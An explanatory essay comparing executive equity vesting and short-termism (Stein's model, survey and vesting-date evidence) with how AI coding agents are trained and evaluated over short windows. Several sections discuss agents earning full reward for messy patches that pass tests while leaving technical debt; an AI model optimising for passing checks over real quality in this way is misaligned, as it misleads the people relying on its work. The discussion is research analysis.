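# Equity vesting, managerial short-termism and the evaluation of long-horizon AI agents

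## What do vesting periods and training episodes have in common?

Equity vests when an employee gains the right to sell shares or exercise options that the company granted earlier. Large companies pay their chief executives heavily in such grants, so vesting dates determine when an executive can first turn a high share price into cash. Short-termism, or myopia, means raising results now by giving up more value later. Economists can look for it by checking what companies do in the months when much of the chief executive's stock vests.

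Developers of AI agents face a similar timing problem. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files, running commands and editing code. Developers mostly train and test agents on results they can check soon after the work ends, but the code or plan an agent produces may have effects for years. In both settings, someone judges actions before their full effects are known, and the later effects count only to the extent that the judge can foresee them.

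### One grant, with dates

Suppose a company grants its chief executive 30,000 restricted shares on March 1, 2024, when the stock trades at $40, so the grant is worth $1.2 million on paper. Because the shares are restricted, she cannot sell them until they vest, and she normally forfeits them if she leaves before then. Many companies instead grant restricted stock units, which entitle the holder to shares once she meets the vesting conditions. According to NASPP's *RSU Basics* (2026), a guide for equity plan administrators, these units are the most common form of equity pay at public companies, and each unit typically represents one share.

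Under gradual ("graded") vesting, 10,000 shares become hers on March 1 each year from 2025 to 2027. Under all-at-once ("cliff") vesting, all 30,000 become hers on March 1, 2027. The schedule affects her incentives. If she plans to sell her shares the day they vest, an extra dollar on the share price on March 1, 2027 is worth $10,000 to her under the gradual schedule and $30,000 under the cliff.

The company might add 60,000 stock options, each a right to buy one share at $40 until 2034, with a third becoming exercisable on each of the same three dates. If the stock is at $50, she makes $10 by exercising an option immediately. If it is at $35, she doesn't exercise. To count options and shares together, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, convert options into shares using delta, the change in an option's value when the share price changes by a dollar. If delta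 is 0.8, the 20,000 options that vest in March 2027 count as 16,000 shares. Add the 10,000 actual shares, multiply by a price of $50 at the end of the previous quarter, and her vesting equity for the quarter is $1.3 million. A 5% rise in the price is worth roughly $65,000 to her on that batch alone.

An executive doesn't have to sell her shares when they vest, but most of her wealth is probably in one company, so it is prudent to sell some. Edmans and colleagues give two more reasons. Vesting usually triggers a tax bill. Many companies also require executives to own a minimum amount of stock, and generally only vested equity counts toward that minimum, so a newly vested batch frees her to sell some of her older shares.

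Companies can also add a holding period or a performance condition to the grant. A holding period makes the executive keep her shares after they vest, so a two-year period would lock the March 2027 shares until March 2029. A performance condition ties vesting to both a date and a result, such as total profits of $900 million over 2024 to 2026. Edmans and colleagues cite earlier research in which 35.3% of stock grants had a performance condition, compared with only 1.9% of option grants. Close to half of the conditions set a share-price target, and 23% set an accounting target. Accounting targets create a second incentive for short-termism, because an executive can cut spending to raise profits enough to trigger her own vesting.

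Most large companies now use a three-year vesting period. Yu (2025), in *Analyzing Time-Based Vesting Periods*, compared annual grants at 500 of the largest companies before and after "say on pay", the advisory vote that US shareholders get on executive pay. Before it, the longest vesting period was three years at 40.5% of companies, four years at 35.7%, and more than four at 11.6%. Now only 6% go beyond four years, and fewer than 2% require a holding period. An executive who starts an eight-year research programme can therefore normally sell the stock she received that year long before anyone knows whether the research worked.

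### One task, with rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt tasks and scoring its attempts. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible next step, based on what the agent has observed so far. In a language-model agent, the policy is the neural network itself. An *action* is one of these steps, such as opening a file or changing a line. A *reward* is a number that the developer's training program assigns, and an *episode* is one run of a task, over which the program adds up the rewards.

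An agent fixing a bug in a software project might read the bug report, search the code, make edits, try them out, and submit its patch after 60 steps. The training program then runs tests that the agent has not seen and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. Developers commonly run the same task several times. If three runs out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing run is 0.625 above the average and each failing run is 0.375 below it. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions in the passing runs more probable and those in the failing runs less probable, then moves on to the next of many thousands of tasks.

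In symbols, if *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t* and the episode ends at step *T*, training pushes up the expected value of

*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>.

The sum leaves out everything that happens after *T*. Many set-ups also discount delayed rewards, but the sum stops at *T* either way. Suppose that one of the three passing patches is a clean fix and another pastes the same special case into four files. Both earn 1, so training strengthens both by the same amount. A short scoring period therefore favours the messy patch only when it is an easier way to pass.

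### Episode, evaluation window, effect horizon

Three lengths of time are easy to confuse here. The episode is the run, perhaps forty minutes from bug report to submission. The evaluation window is the period whose results count towards the score, in training or in a test. In the example, it is the moment of submission, when the state of the code is scored. The effect horizon is how long the consequences last, which might be the four years that the patch stays in the product.

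These can vary independently. A developer could let the agent work for forty minutes, then wait a month and count the bugs that users report before scoring it. The episode's work would be as short as before, but the evaluation window would be much longer. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, has an evaluation window even though nobody trains on the result. A three-day job can have an effect horizon of an afternoon if all it produces is a chart for one meeting.

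For the chief executive, a three-year performance period is an evaluation window in this sense. A vesting date works a little differently, because the share price on that date reflects investors' guesses about the future. If investors could see the full value of every research project, it would not matter much when she sold. Her pay horizon, which is how far ahead results still affect what she earns, also extends past the next vesting date as long as she has later batches still to vest.

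### The cancelled project and the untidy patch

In January 2027, two months before her shares vest, the chief executive cancels $6 million of research that would have produced $9 million of value in today's money. Shareholders as a group are $3 million worse off. Yet the quarter's pre-tax profit rises by $6 million, because companies generally deduct research spending from profit as it occurs. Edmans and colleagues single out research because it lowers earnings immediately, while the cash it generates typically comes much later and is hard for even forward-looking investors to value. If investors take the better quarter as a sign of lasting strength, the share price rises, she sells in March, and whoever holds the stock in the 2030s bears most of the loss. Formal models going back to Jeremy Stein's papers of 1988 and 1989 cover why investors might allow this.

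The coding agent's version of short-termism is a patch that passes the current tests but makes later work harder. Programmers call this technical debt, which *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) defines as design or implementation choices that put short-term speed ahead of long-term quality. Researchers have started to measure whether agents accumulate it, and their results do not quite agree.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real software projects and had agents write them again. They kept only the agent versions that restored the original behaviour according to the tests. Then they gave an agent the same follow-on task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent code. The success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 pairings of four models with four benchmarks. The largest drop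 was 13.1 percentage points, for the model GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of longer jobs that touch several files. Small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained the gap better than standard measures of code complexity, which mostly failed to explain it.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built 100 chains of three maintenance tasks each from the histories of 50 projects. An agent did every later task from two starting points, the developers' code and the code it had left behind. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own code. Most of this gap came from plain errors. Two-thirds of the code bases that agents inherited from themselves already failed tests from earlier tasks. The gap disappeared where the inherited code passed all of those tests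 and had not already solved the next task by accident.

The two teams disagree about whether code that is fine today makes later work harder, which is the case that resembles the cancelled research project. Patel and colleagues find that it does, and Pan and colleagues do not. The size of the tasks may partly explain the disagreement. In the chains of Pan and colleagues, the typical developer patch changed 17 lines in one file, and a change that small can do only limited damage to a program's structure. Both teams also measured the effect on later agents, which may differ from the effect on human programmers.

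Neither experiment shows that short scoring periods cause the awkward code, because neither compared an agent trained on immediate tests with one trained on the state of the code a year later. The agents may write awkward code simply because they are not yet good designers. Even proof that the reward favours awkward code would not establish what goals an agent acquires in training. It could learn a habit of quick fixes without having any preference between this week and next year.

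### How long agents work, and what "time horizon" measures

Agents now take on jobs that would occupy a person for several working days. The standard evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

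METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method behind its earlier figures. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. It runs each model six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. It then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

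*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>),

where *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half. With β at 1 and a horizon of two hours, a model would succeed on an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

Time horizon estimates are less precise than they look. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold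 increases in human time.

Despite its name, the time horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long a model can act by itself, according to METR. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 27 hours does not mean that the agent works for 27 hours. Nor does the measure show how far ahead an agent plans, or whether it gives any weight to what happens after it finishes. A person can change one line in a payment system in two minutes and the change can matter for ten years, but on METR's scale that is a two-minute task. METR counts only work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task.

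METR's main tasks, like the bug-fixing example, have a short evaluation window. METR describes them as self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check automatically, and warns that most real jobs are messier. Agents have improved fastest on tasks like these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier clearly below it.

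## Why would a manager give up long-run value for a higher share price today?

The chief executive who cancelled $6 million of research gained only because investors took the better quarter as good news. Investors know that executives can do this, so they should ask where the extra profit came from. Many economists have therefore concluded that a manager who cares about her company's share price has no reason to be short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out the ideal behind this view, a perfect market in which the price rises as soon as a company commits to a worthwhile modernization, so that even the shortest-term shareholders gain. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that short-termism can arise when managers hold too little stock.

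Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, disputed this with a model in which managers sacrifice long-run value even though investors are fully rational and are never fooled. The more managers care about today's share price, the more value they sacrifice.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Stein starts with a company whose earnings, before any manipulation, have a permanent part, which drifts over the years, and a temporary part, which is luck and lasts one period. Neither investors nor the manager can tell the two apart. A good year is therefore some evidence of a better company, so investors raise their forecast of all later earnings by a fraction α₀ of any surprise. If the permanent shocks have half the variance of the temporary ones, α₀ is 0.5. With a discount rate *r* of 10%, an extra dollar of earnings then adds α₀/*r*, or $5, to the value of the stock,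 because investors expect another 50 cents every year from then on.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's. She might skip a good project or sell an asset too early. If she borrows *b*, next year's earnings fall by *c*(*b*). The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + *r*, so it just breaks even. Each further dollar costs more, because she gives up the least valuable projects first. The company is worth most when she borrows nothing, but investors cannot see *b*.

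She then sells a fraction π of her shares at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein deliberately leaves the reason open. π could be the chance of a takeover that forces her to hand over her shares, or it could reflect pay tied to the current price. It could equally reflect a plan to sell shares on the date they vest.

Investors work out how much a manager in her position will borrow, subtract that amount from reported earnings, and base their forecasts on the remainder. They subtract the same amount whatever she actually does, so if she borrows nothing, they conclude that the business has weakened. If she borrows what they expect, she only gets a fair price. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off with honest earnings and trusting investors, but trusting investors would give her a reason to cheat. Economists call such behaviour signal-jamming because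 it interferes with the signal that investors use.

In the steady state, her borrowing satisfies

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀/*r*],

where *c*′(*b*) is the cost of the last dollar borrowed. If π is zero, this equals 1 + *r* and she does no damage. Otherwise one can read *c*′(*b*) − 1 as the return she demands before she will invest. With the numbers above and π at just 0.1, she turns down any project that returns less than 83%. No real company behaves like that. The model assumes that all of the investment is invisible and that nothing except her remaining shares restrains her, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

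### A simplified version with numbers

A stripped-down version, which is not Stein's own, makes the trap easier to see. The manager puts weight *w* on today's price and 1 − *w* on long-run value. Each extra dollar of earnings adds *m* dollars to the price, counted for the whole company. Borrowing *b* costs the company *kb*²/2 in long-run value, after allowing for the money brought forward. Taking the investors' expectations as given, she chooses *b* to maximise

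*wmb* − (1 − *w*)*kb*²/2.

One more borrowed dollar gains her *wm* and costs her (1 − *w*)*kb*. She stops where the two are equal, at

*b* = *wm*/((1 − *w*)*k*).

Let *m* be 5 and *k* be 1, with amounts in millions of dollars. If *w*, the weight on today's price, is 0.1, the manager borrows 0.56 and the company loses 0.15. If *w* is 0.3, she borrows 2.14 and the company loses 2.30. Tripling the weight nearly quadruples the borrowing, and the loss becomes about fifteen times as large because it grows with the square of the borrowing.

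The table gives her payoff when *w* is 0.3, measured against a company where nobody borrows and nobody expects it.

| | She borrows nothing | She borrows 2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect no borrowing | 0 | +1.61 |
| Investors expect her to borrow 2.14 | −3.90 | −2.30 |

She does better by borrowing in either row. The −3.90 is her loss when she doesn't borrow but investors assume she has. They subtract 2.14 for borrowing that never happened, which lowers the price by 10.71, and they take another 2.30 off the price for the damage they assume she has done. Since 30% of her payoff depends on that price, she loses 3.90. So she borrows, investors are right to expect it, and everyone ends up at −2.30. She would gladly promise to stop if she could prove that she had kept the promise.

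### How soon she sells, and how much she owns

The formula for *b* does not include the number of shares she owns. If the company doubles her holding and she still sells the same fraction, her gain from a higher price and her loss from lower long-run value both double, so she borrows as much as before. A manager with 300,000 shares who sells 30,000 of them (*w* = 0.1) does less harm than one with 30,000 shares who sells 9,000 (*w* = 0.3).

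Simply giving managers more stock may not curb short-termism, because shares that a manager can sell next month encourage it, while shares she must keep for years discourage it. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, make the same point about Stein's models, in which short-termism depends on the horizon of a manager's incentives rather than their magnitude. They think this may explain why earlier studies conflict. Three studies found that a chief executive's total exposure to the share price was associated with more earnings management, while a fourth found no link to accounting fraud.

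The cancellation is exact only because the manager in the model cares about nothing except her shares. If cutting a project is also unpleasant for her however many shares she sells, for example because she has to face the board, she might do it before a large sale but not before a small one. This is a reason to consider the dollar value of the shares she is about to sell as well as the fraction of her holdings they represent. Edmans and colleagues use the dollar value in their study linking vesting to lower investment, and control separately for the manager's other equity.

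### What investors can't see

Now suppose that investors can see the borrowing and know what it costs. They no longer treat a borrowed dollar as good news, and the price falls by the full *kb*²/2. The manager loses on the shares she sells as well as on those she keeps, so she borrows nothing, whatever the value of *w*. This result requires investors to know the cost as well as see the borrowing. They may see that research spending fell by $6 million but not know whether the cancelled project was worth $9 million or $3 million.

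Stein therefore expects short-termism mainly where investment is hard to distinguish from ordinary costs. A new factory is easy to spot, but the wages of extra staff who look after clients look like any other operating expense, even though their work may build loyalty for years. A company whose customers find it hard to switch can also invest by charging less now to win market share, so a short-sighted manager sets prices too high. This makes the theory hard to test, because company accounts best record the investments that managers are least likely to sacrifice.

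Share prices usually rise when companies announce new capital spending. Jensen took this to mean that managers have no reason to hold back on investment. Stein replies that prices would also rise if managers were investing too little. If a manager accepts only projects that return 30% when 10% would be enough, any project she announces must be very good. The size of the price rise therefore gives no information about the projects she rejected.

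Jensen's other example was the biotechnology start-up, which can have a high share price while losing money. Stein answers that current earnings are a poor guide to the future of a company whose main product does not exist yet, so α₀ is small and the manager gains little by inflating them. Managers of mature companies may face more pressure. By his formula, some of the temptation would remain even if α₀ were zero, because the manager collects the borrowed dollar as a dividend and then sells part of her stake before the repayment is due.

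Stein also describes a case in which the accounting rules changed. In 1980 the chipmaker Analog Devices set up a venture arm, which had invested over $28 million in more than a dozen young technology firms by the end of 1984. The firms' losses generally stayed out of Analog's income statement until a new standard required Analog to include them from 1985. Over the next three years they averaged 18% of profits. Analog's new venture investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987. The timing fits the theory, but this is one company, and its in-house research kept growing quickly even though it also lowered reported earnings.

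### Reputation in place of shares

A manager can be short-sighted without owning any stock. In Narayanan's (1985) model, she has private information about her decisions, and her wage depends on how able people think she is. Quick profits build her reputation and so raise her pay sooner, even if shareholders would have preferred the slower project. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) describes the general mechanism as an implicit contract. Employers use this year's output to judge her ability and set her later wages, though they do not pay her for it directly.

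Narayanan finds that the temptation is weaker for managers with more experience or longer contracts, and at riskier companies. The reasons are probably much like those behind α₀. One good year does little to change an experienced manager's reputation, and at a risky company it could easily be luck. A long contract gives the slower project time to show results before the next pay negotiation. If this is right, later vesting would solve only part of the problem, because a young manager hoping for a better job would still want good results soon.

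Paying managers in stock may even lead them to invest too much in the long term. In a later model, presented in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, Narayanan (1996) found that managers paid entirely in cash invest too little in the long term and those paid entirely in stock invest too much, while a mix of cash and restricted stock can lead them to invest the right amount.

### When shareholders want short-termism

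In Stein's model, shareholders would stop the borrowing if they could. *Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) models a market in which current shareholders may encourage it.

They start by assuming that investors disagree. Suppose two groups both value a share at $50 today. Both know that next year's news will raise one group's valuation to $60 and lower the other's to $40, but neither knows which group will be which. If pessimists can't easily bet against the stock, the optimists will set the price, so it will be $60 either way. Ignoring interest, the share is then worth $60 today to anyone willing to resell it, including $10 for the chance to sell to an optimist.

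Current shareholders who sell in time gain if the manager makes this speculative part bigger, even if doing so somewhat harms the underlying business. Bolton and his co-authors show that the best pay contract for these shareholders may therefore stress short-term stock performance. The investors who buy at the inflated price bear the loss. Giving shareholders more say over pay would not obviously help in such a market, since they already have the contract they want. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2021) tested the theory in *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets*, using a change imposed from outside the companies, and report that the evidence supports it.

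Shareholders can also have a more benign reason to favour short horizons. In the model in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (Thakor, 2020), managers like long projects because these let them extract more from the company for themselves, so some companies are worth more if they stick to short projects. This doesn't contradict Stein, because Thakor uses "short-termism" for the choice of a short horizon, whether or not it destroys value. But it means that a fall in investment alone doesn't prove that a manager has sacrificed long-run value. Stein concedes something similar about leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. Companies tend to cut costs and investment afterwards, which could eliminate waste, good projects, or some of each.

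### What finance executives told researchers

The best-known direct evidence comes from *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, for which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, in late 2003 and interviewed another 20. Their headline finding is that 78% would sacrifice value, but later writers often misstate why.

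The question was how much value the company would give up "to avoid a bumpy earnings path". Of respondents at public companies, 22% answered none, 52% a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one. The 78% who would give up some value were therefore answering a question about smoothing earnings, and two-thirds of them chose "small". Smoothing overlaps with hitting a target, but it can also mean holding back profit in a good year. An early announcement from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, described the result more loosely, giving the purpose as meeting earnings expectations. Edmans and colleagues likewise write that 78% would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

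A separate question asked which steps a company "might" take if, near the end of a quarter, it could fall short of its earnings target. About 80% agreed that it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. This option didn't mention any loss of value, and some of those cuts could be harmless. 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value", which is the option closest to Stein's borrowing. Only 7.9% agreed that it might change accounting assumptions. Graham and colleagues warn that executives may have been more willing to admit to business decisions than to accounting ones so soon after the Enron scandal.

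The most informative question, I would argue—

because it put numbers on the choice—described a project returning 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. Taking it would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90. When the company would still reach $1.90 with the project, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% on average (a different 80% from the one about spending cuts). When the project would take earnings from $1.90 to $1.80, the chance fell to 59%. It was 55% for a company already heading for $1.80, and 52% for one heading for $1.40.

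The simplified model doesn't predict this pattern. With a constant *m*, ten cents of earnings matter equally at every earnings level, so the four answers should be the same. The sharp drop at $1.90 suggests that *m* is much larger around the analysts' forecast. In interviews, executives gave a reason that is very close to Stein's trap. They said the market expects any well-run company to "find the money" for a cent or two of earnings, so it assumes that a company that misses has deeper problems. One compared a miss to seeing a single cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. Many felt that giving up long-run value was the lesser evil.

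Their stated motives fit both the share-price and the reputation theories. Over 80% agreed that meeting earnings benchmarks helps maintain or raise the share price, and 77% agreed that it helps management's outside reputation. Only 40% agreed that it helps employees earn bonuses.

Other answers fit Stein's argument less well. His argument about start-ups might suggest that technology companies face less pressure, but only 7.7% of them would sacrifice no value for smooth earnings, compared with 23.8% of other companies. This is a weak test because the sample contained few start-ups. The 46 private companies, which have no traded share price to protect, were at least as willing as public ones to give up value. One private company's finance chief said that smooth earnings keep the bank from getting nervous.

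The response rate was 10.4%, and the answers record what executives believed they would do. A follow-up article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), states that companies striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did. That comparison needs a dollar total, which the survey's answers of "small", "moderate" and "large" cannot support on their own. The researchers also did not sort the answers by when executives' shares would vest, so the survey cannot show whether managers who are about to sell behave differently from other managers.

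## Do executives cut investment when their shares are about to vest?

To find out whether managers behave differently when they are about to sell stock, researchers need to know when managers expect to sell, and no company publishes that. The date a chief executive's stock vests is a better substitute than the published figures for how much stock she owns or has sold, because her board usually set the date years earlier.

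### What holdings and sales leave out

Edmans and colleagues start from a simple account of a chief executive's wealth. Suppose she has *n* shares and plans to sell a fraction ω₀ of them this quarter, ω₁ next quarter, and so on. Her wealth is then

*W* = *S* + *n*[ω₀*P*₀ + ω₁E(*P*₁) + ω₂E(*P*₂) + …],

where *S* is her salary, *P*₀ is this quarter's share price and E(*P*₁) is the price she expects next quarter. If she can push up today's price by 1%, she gains 1% of *n*ω₀*P*₀, which is the value of the shares she plans to sell now. The standard measure of incentives is *n*P₀, the value of everything she owns, which also counts the shares she has no plan to sell.

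Actual share sales can also be a misleading measure of short-term incentives, though they seem more direct. Suppose the chief executive learns privately that her main product is about to lose its market. She will probably sell some stock and stop investing in the product, so sales and cuts go together even though neither caused the other. She might also sell unexpectedly because of a divorce, and that sale can't have influenced what she did to the research budget two months earlier. How much stock she holds is also partly her own choice. If she has private reasons for optimism, she may keep her stock and invest more.

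Vesting dates avoid most of this. The cliff grant of March 2024 vests in March 2027 however the business does that winter, and the chief executive knows the date in advance, so she has time to act on it. Fixed vesting dates are therefore close to a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control expose some people to a treatment and not others. They fall short of one because boards choose the schedules and the value of what vests depends on the recent share price.

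### Building the measure from pay disclosures

Since 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, has required companies to report each grant awarded to top executives separately instead of only reporting totals. The data firm Equilar compiles these reports for the companies in the Russell 3000 index, and Edmans and colleagues bought its records for 2006 to 2010.

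The reports show which options are still unvested at the end of each year, so the researchers find the number that vested by subtraction. For each batch with the same exercise price and expiry date,

options vested = unvested a year ago + newly granted − unvested now.

Options normally vest and expire on anniversaries of the grant, so the expiry date also tells the researchers which quarter to put them in.

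Their worked example is James McCann, then chief executive of the flower retailer 1-800-Flowers.com. In June 2008 he had 30,000 unvested options with an exercise price of $6.52, expiring on October 13, 2015. A year later he had 20,000 and had received no more on those terms, so 10,000 must have vested, in October 2008. Another 10,000, with an exercise price of $8.45, vested that December. The stock was at $6.02, so he would have lost money by exercising either batch immediately. But the options had six or seven years left to run, and the two batches together count as 16,345 shares after the conversion by delta.

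Restricted shares have no expiry date, so working out when they vest takes some guesswork. In the same fiscal year, 67,434 of McCann's shares vested, none of them from the two grants whose dates Equilar recorded. The researchers assumed that his company makes its grants in October and May every year, and split the shares evenly between those months.

| Quarter | Vesting options, in share equivalents | Vesting shares | Price at end of previous quarter | Vesting equity |
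|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2008 | 0 | 0 | – | $0 |
| October–December 2008 | 16,345 | 33,717 | $6.02 | $301,376 |
| January–March 2009 | 0 | 0 | – | $0 |
| April–June 2009 | 0 | 33,717 | $2.07 | $69,794 |

The assumption about months is reasonable, since 83% of companies that made more than one grant of restricted stock after 2006 used the same calendar month more than once. The study's results also hold when the researchers estimate the dates in other ways or count only options that were worth exercising.

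McCann's case shows why total holdings are a blunt measure. He already had about $236 million of vested equity, so nothing that vested in October 2008 would have visibly changed the total. His case also raises a question about the new measure, because $301,000 of newly vested equity probably didn't matter to someone who could have sold millions in any quarter. He is an extreme case, but the typical chief executive in the study also had far more equity already vested ($13.3 million) than vested in an average quarter ($785,000).

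Edmans and colleagues answer that executives are less free to sell shares than they appear. Besides meeting ownership rules and paying the tax due at vesting, a chief executive may want to keep a certain number of votes or hold enough stock to show confidence in the company. Unvested equity carries no votes, so when a new batch vests, she can sell older shares without falling below the level she wants to keep. The argument holds as long as she sells more than she otherwise would, even if she doesn't sell everything that vests.

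### What happened to investment

The sample has 26,724 firm-CEO-quarters, each covering one chief executive at one company for one quarter. They come from 2,043 companies in fiscal years 2007 to 2010, excluding financial firms and utilities. No equity vests in 62% of the quarters, so the comparison is mostly between quarters when some equity vests and quarters when none does.

The researchers estimate

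Δ*I*<sub>q</sub> = *a* + β*V*<sub>q</sub> + γ*X*<sub>q−1</sub> + *e*<sub>q</sub>.

Here Δ*I*<sub>q</sub> is the change in investment since the previous quarter, as a fraction of the company's total assets, and *V*<sub>q</sub> is vesting equity in billions of dollars. *X* covers other influences, including the chief executive's other equity, salary, bonus, age and tenure, and the company's valuation, recent stock return, cash, debt and profits. *e*<sub>q</sub> is the unexplained remainder.

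They also add fixed effects, which are separate baselines for each company, each year and each quarter of the year. With the company baselines, the estimate compares each company with itself over time, so it doesn't matter if firms that pay heavily in stock also happen to invest less. The year baselines remove the effect of a year that was bad for every company, and the quarter baselines remove seasonal patterns that all companies share.

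If vesting leads to short-termism, β should be negative. It is −0.224 for research spending plus net capital investment. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity ($2.3 million) is associated with a fall in quarterly investment of 0.052% of assets. Annualized, this is the 0.2% that Edmans and colleagues report, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. For the median company, which has assets of $856 million, the fall is about $1.8 million a year.

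The $1.8 million figure is an annual rate. The median company invests about $450,000 less in the vesting quarter, and the shortfall reaches $1.8 million only if investment stays at the lower level for a full year. There is some evidence that it doesn't, since investment growth tends to recover over the following three quarters, although the recovery isn't statistically significant for every measure. So the typical response may be to start a project a few months late. That can still be expensive in a market that moves quickly, but it is much milder than the cancelled research project in Stein's kind of story.

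All five of the study's investment measures fall when more equity vests. Research spending accounts for only about a quarter of the combined fall, and capital investment for most of the rest. This is a little surprising, because capital investment is easier for investors to see and cutting it raises profit only gradually, through lower depreciation and interest. However, the study counts unreported research spending as zero, and company accounts don't show the less visible cuts that Stein's theory predicts best.

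The results are weaker for the level of investment than for its change. The estimates are negative for all five measures, but only one is significant at the 5% level and another at the 10% level. Edmans and colleagues suggest that slowing hiring is cheaper than laying off staff, which would explain why the change in investment responds more than the level.

The coefficient on unvested equity is never significant, so the estimates also do not show that unvested stock protects investment. This is a poor test of the theory because the variable combines shares that vest in fifteen months with shares that vest in four years.

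### From vesting to selling

If the theory is right, vesting affects investment because it leads executives to sell shares. A rise of one standard deviation in vesting equity is associated with $140,000 more in share sales in the same quarter, or 16% of the average. The link is statistically strong but not large, at about six cents of sales for each extra dollar that vests.

Edmans and colleagues then use two-stage least squares. They first predict each chief executive's share sales from her vesting equity and the other variables. They then relate investment to the predicted sales, which leave out sales she made for reasons unconnected with vesting. Each extra $1 million of predicted sales is associated with a fall in quarterly investment of about 0.38% of assets, or $3.3 million at the median company. When they use actual sales instead, the relationship is close to zero. They think the most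 likely reason is that actual sales include many that the chief executive didn't plan, which is the measurement problem that led them to use vesting dates.

The two-stage result restates the original finding per dollar sold, so it adds little independent confirmation. Because vesting is the only variable used to predict sales, the result equals the effect of vesting on investment divided by its effect on sales (0.224 divided by 0.059 is about 3.8). It is valid only if vesting affects investment entirely through sales in that quarter. If an executive waits until the next quarter to sell, or if vesting makes her more willing to leave the company, the estimate of $3.3 million per $1 million sold is too high.

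Chief executives who are about to sell shares might also cut investment to avoid risk, rather than to raise this quarter's profits. Edmans and colleagues cite work by Salitskiy that links vesting equity to lower risk-taking, and a chief executive might put off a risky investment simply to avoid bad news before the sale. Their results hold after controlling for how much the chief executive's options reward risk, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The pattern in earnings also counts against it. When more equity vests, companies are more likely to beat analysts' forecasts by a cent or less (the chance rises by 4 percentage points from a base of 11.1%), but no more likely to beat them by a wider margin. This fits Graham and colleagues' survey, in which executives were most reluctant to invest when doing so would make them miss the forecast.

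### Did boards choose the dates for a reason?

The design assumes that vesting dates are unrelated to a company's current prospects. Grants with performance conditions violate this assumption, because an investment cut could cause the vesting rather than result from it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only grants that vest with time, and all five measures still fell significantly. Most of the vesting equity in the sample is options anyway, and options rarely have performance conditions.

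The study's evidence is weaker for stock than for options, which limits how well it applies to pay today. Restricted stock units have since become the most common form of equity pay. When the two are tested separately, vesting options have a significant effect on four of the five investment measures, including both combined ones, while vesting stock has a significant effect on only two, neither of them combined. Stock may still have an effect, because on the broadest measure its estimate is nearly the same size as the one for options, though about three times less precise.

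Boards might also have scheduled equity to vest when they expected investment opportunities to decline. Gopalan and colleagues found that companies with more research and more valuable growth prospects pay their executives over longer periods. But to explain these results, a board would have to predict the exact quarter of a slowdown several years ahead. When Edmans and colleagues keep only grants at least two years old, investment still falls on all five measures, though one decline is significant only at the 10% level. The effect is also generally weaker at young and small companies, where boards would have the most reason to time vesting around good opportunities.

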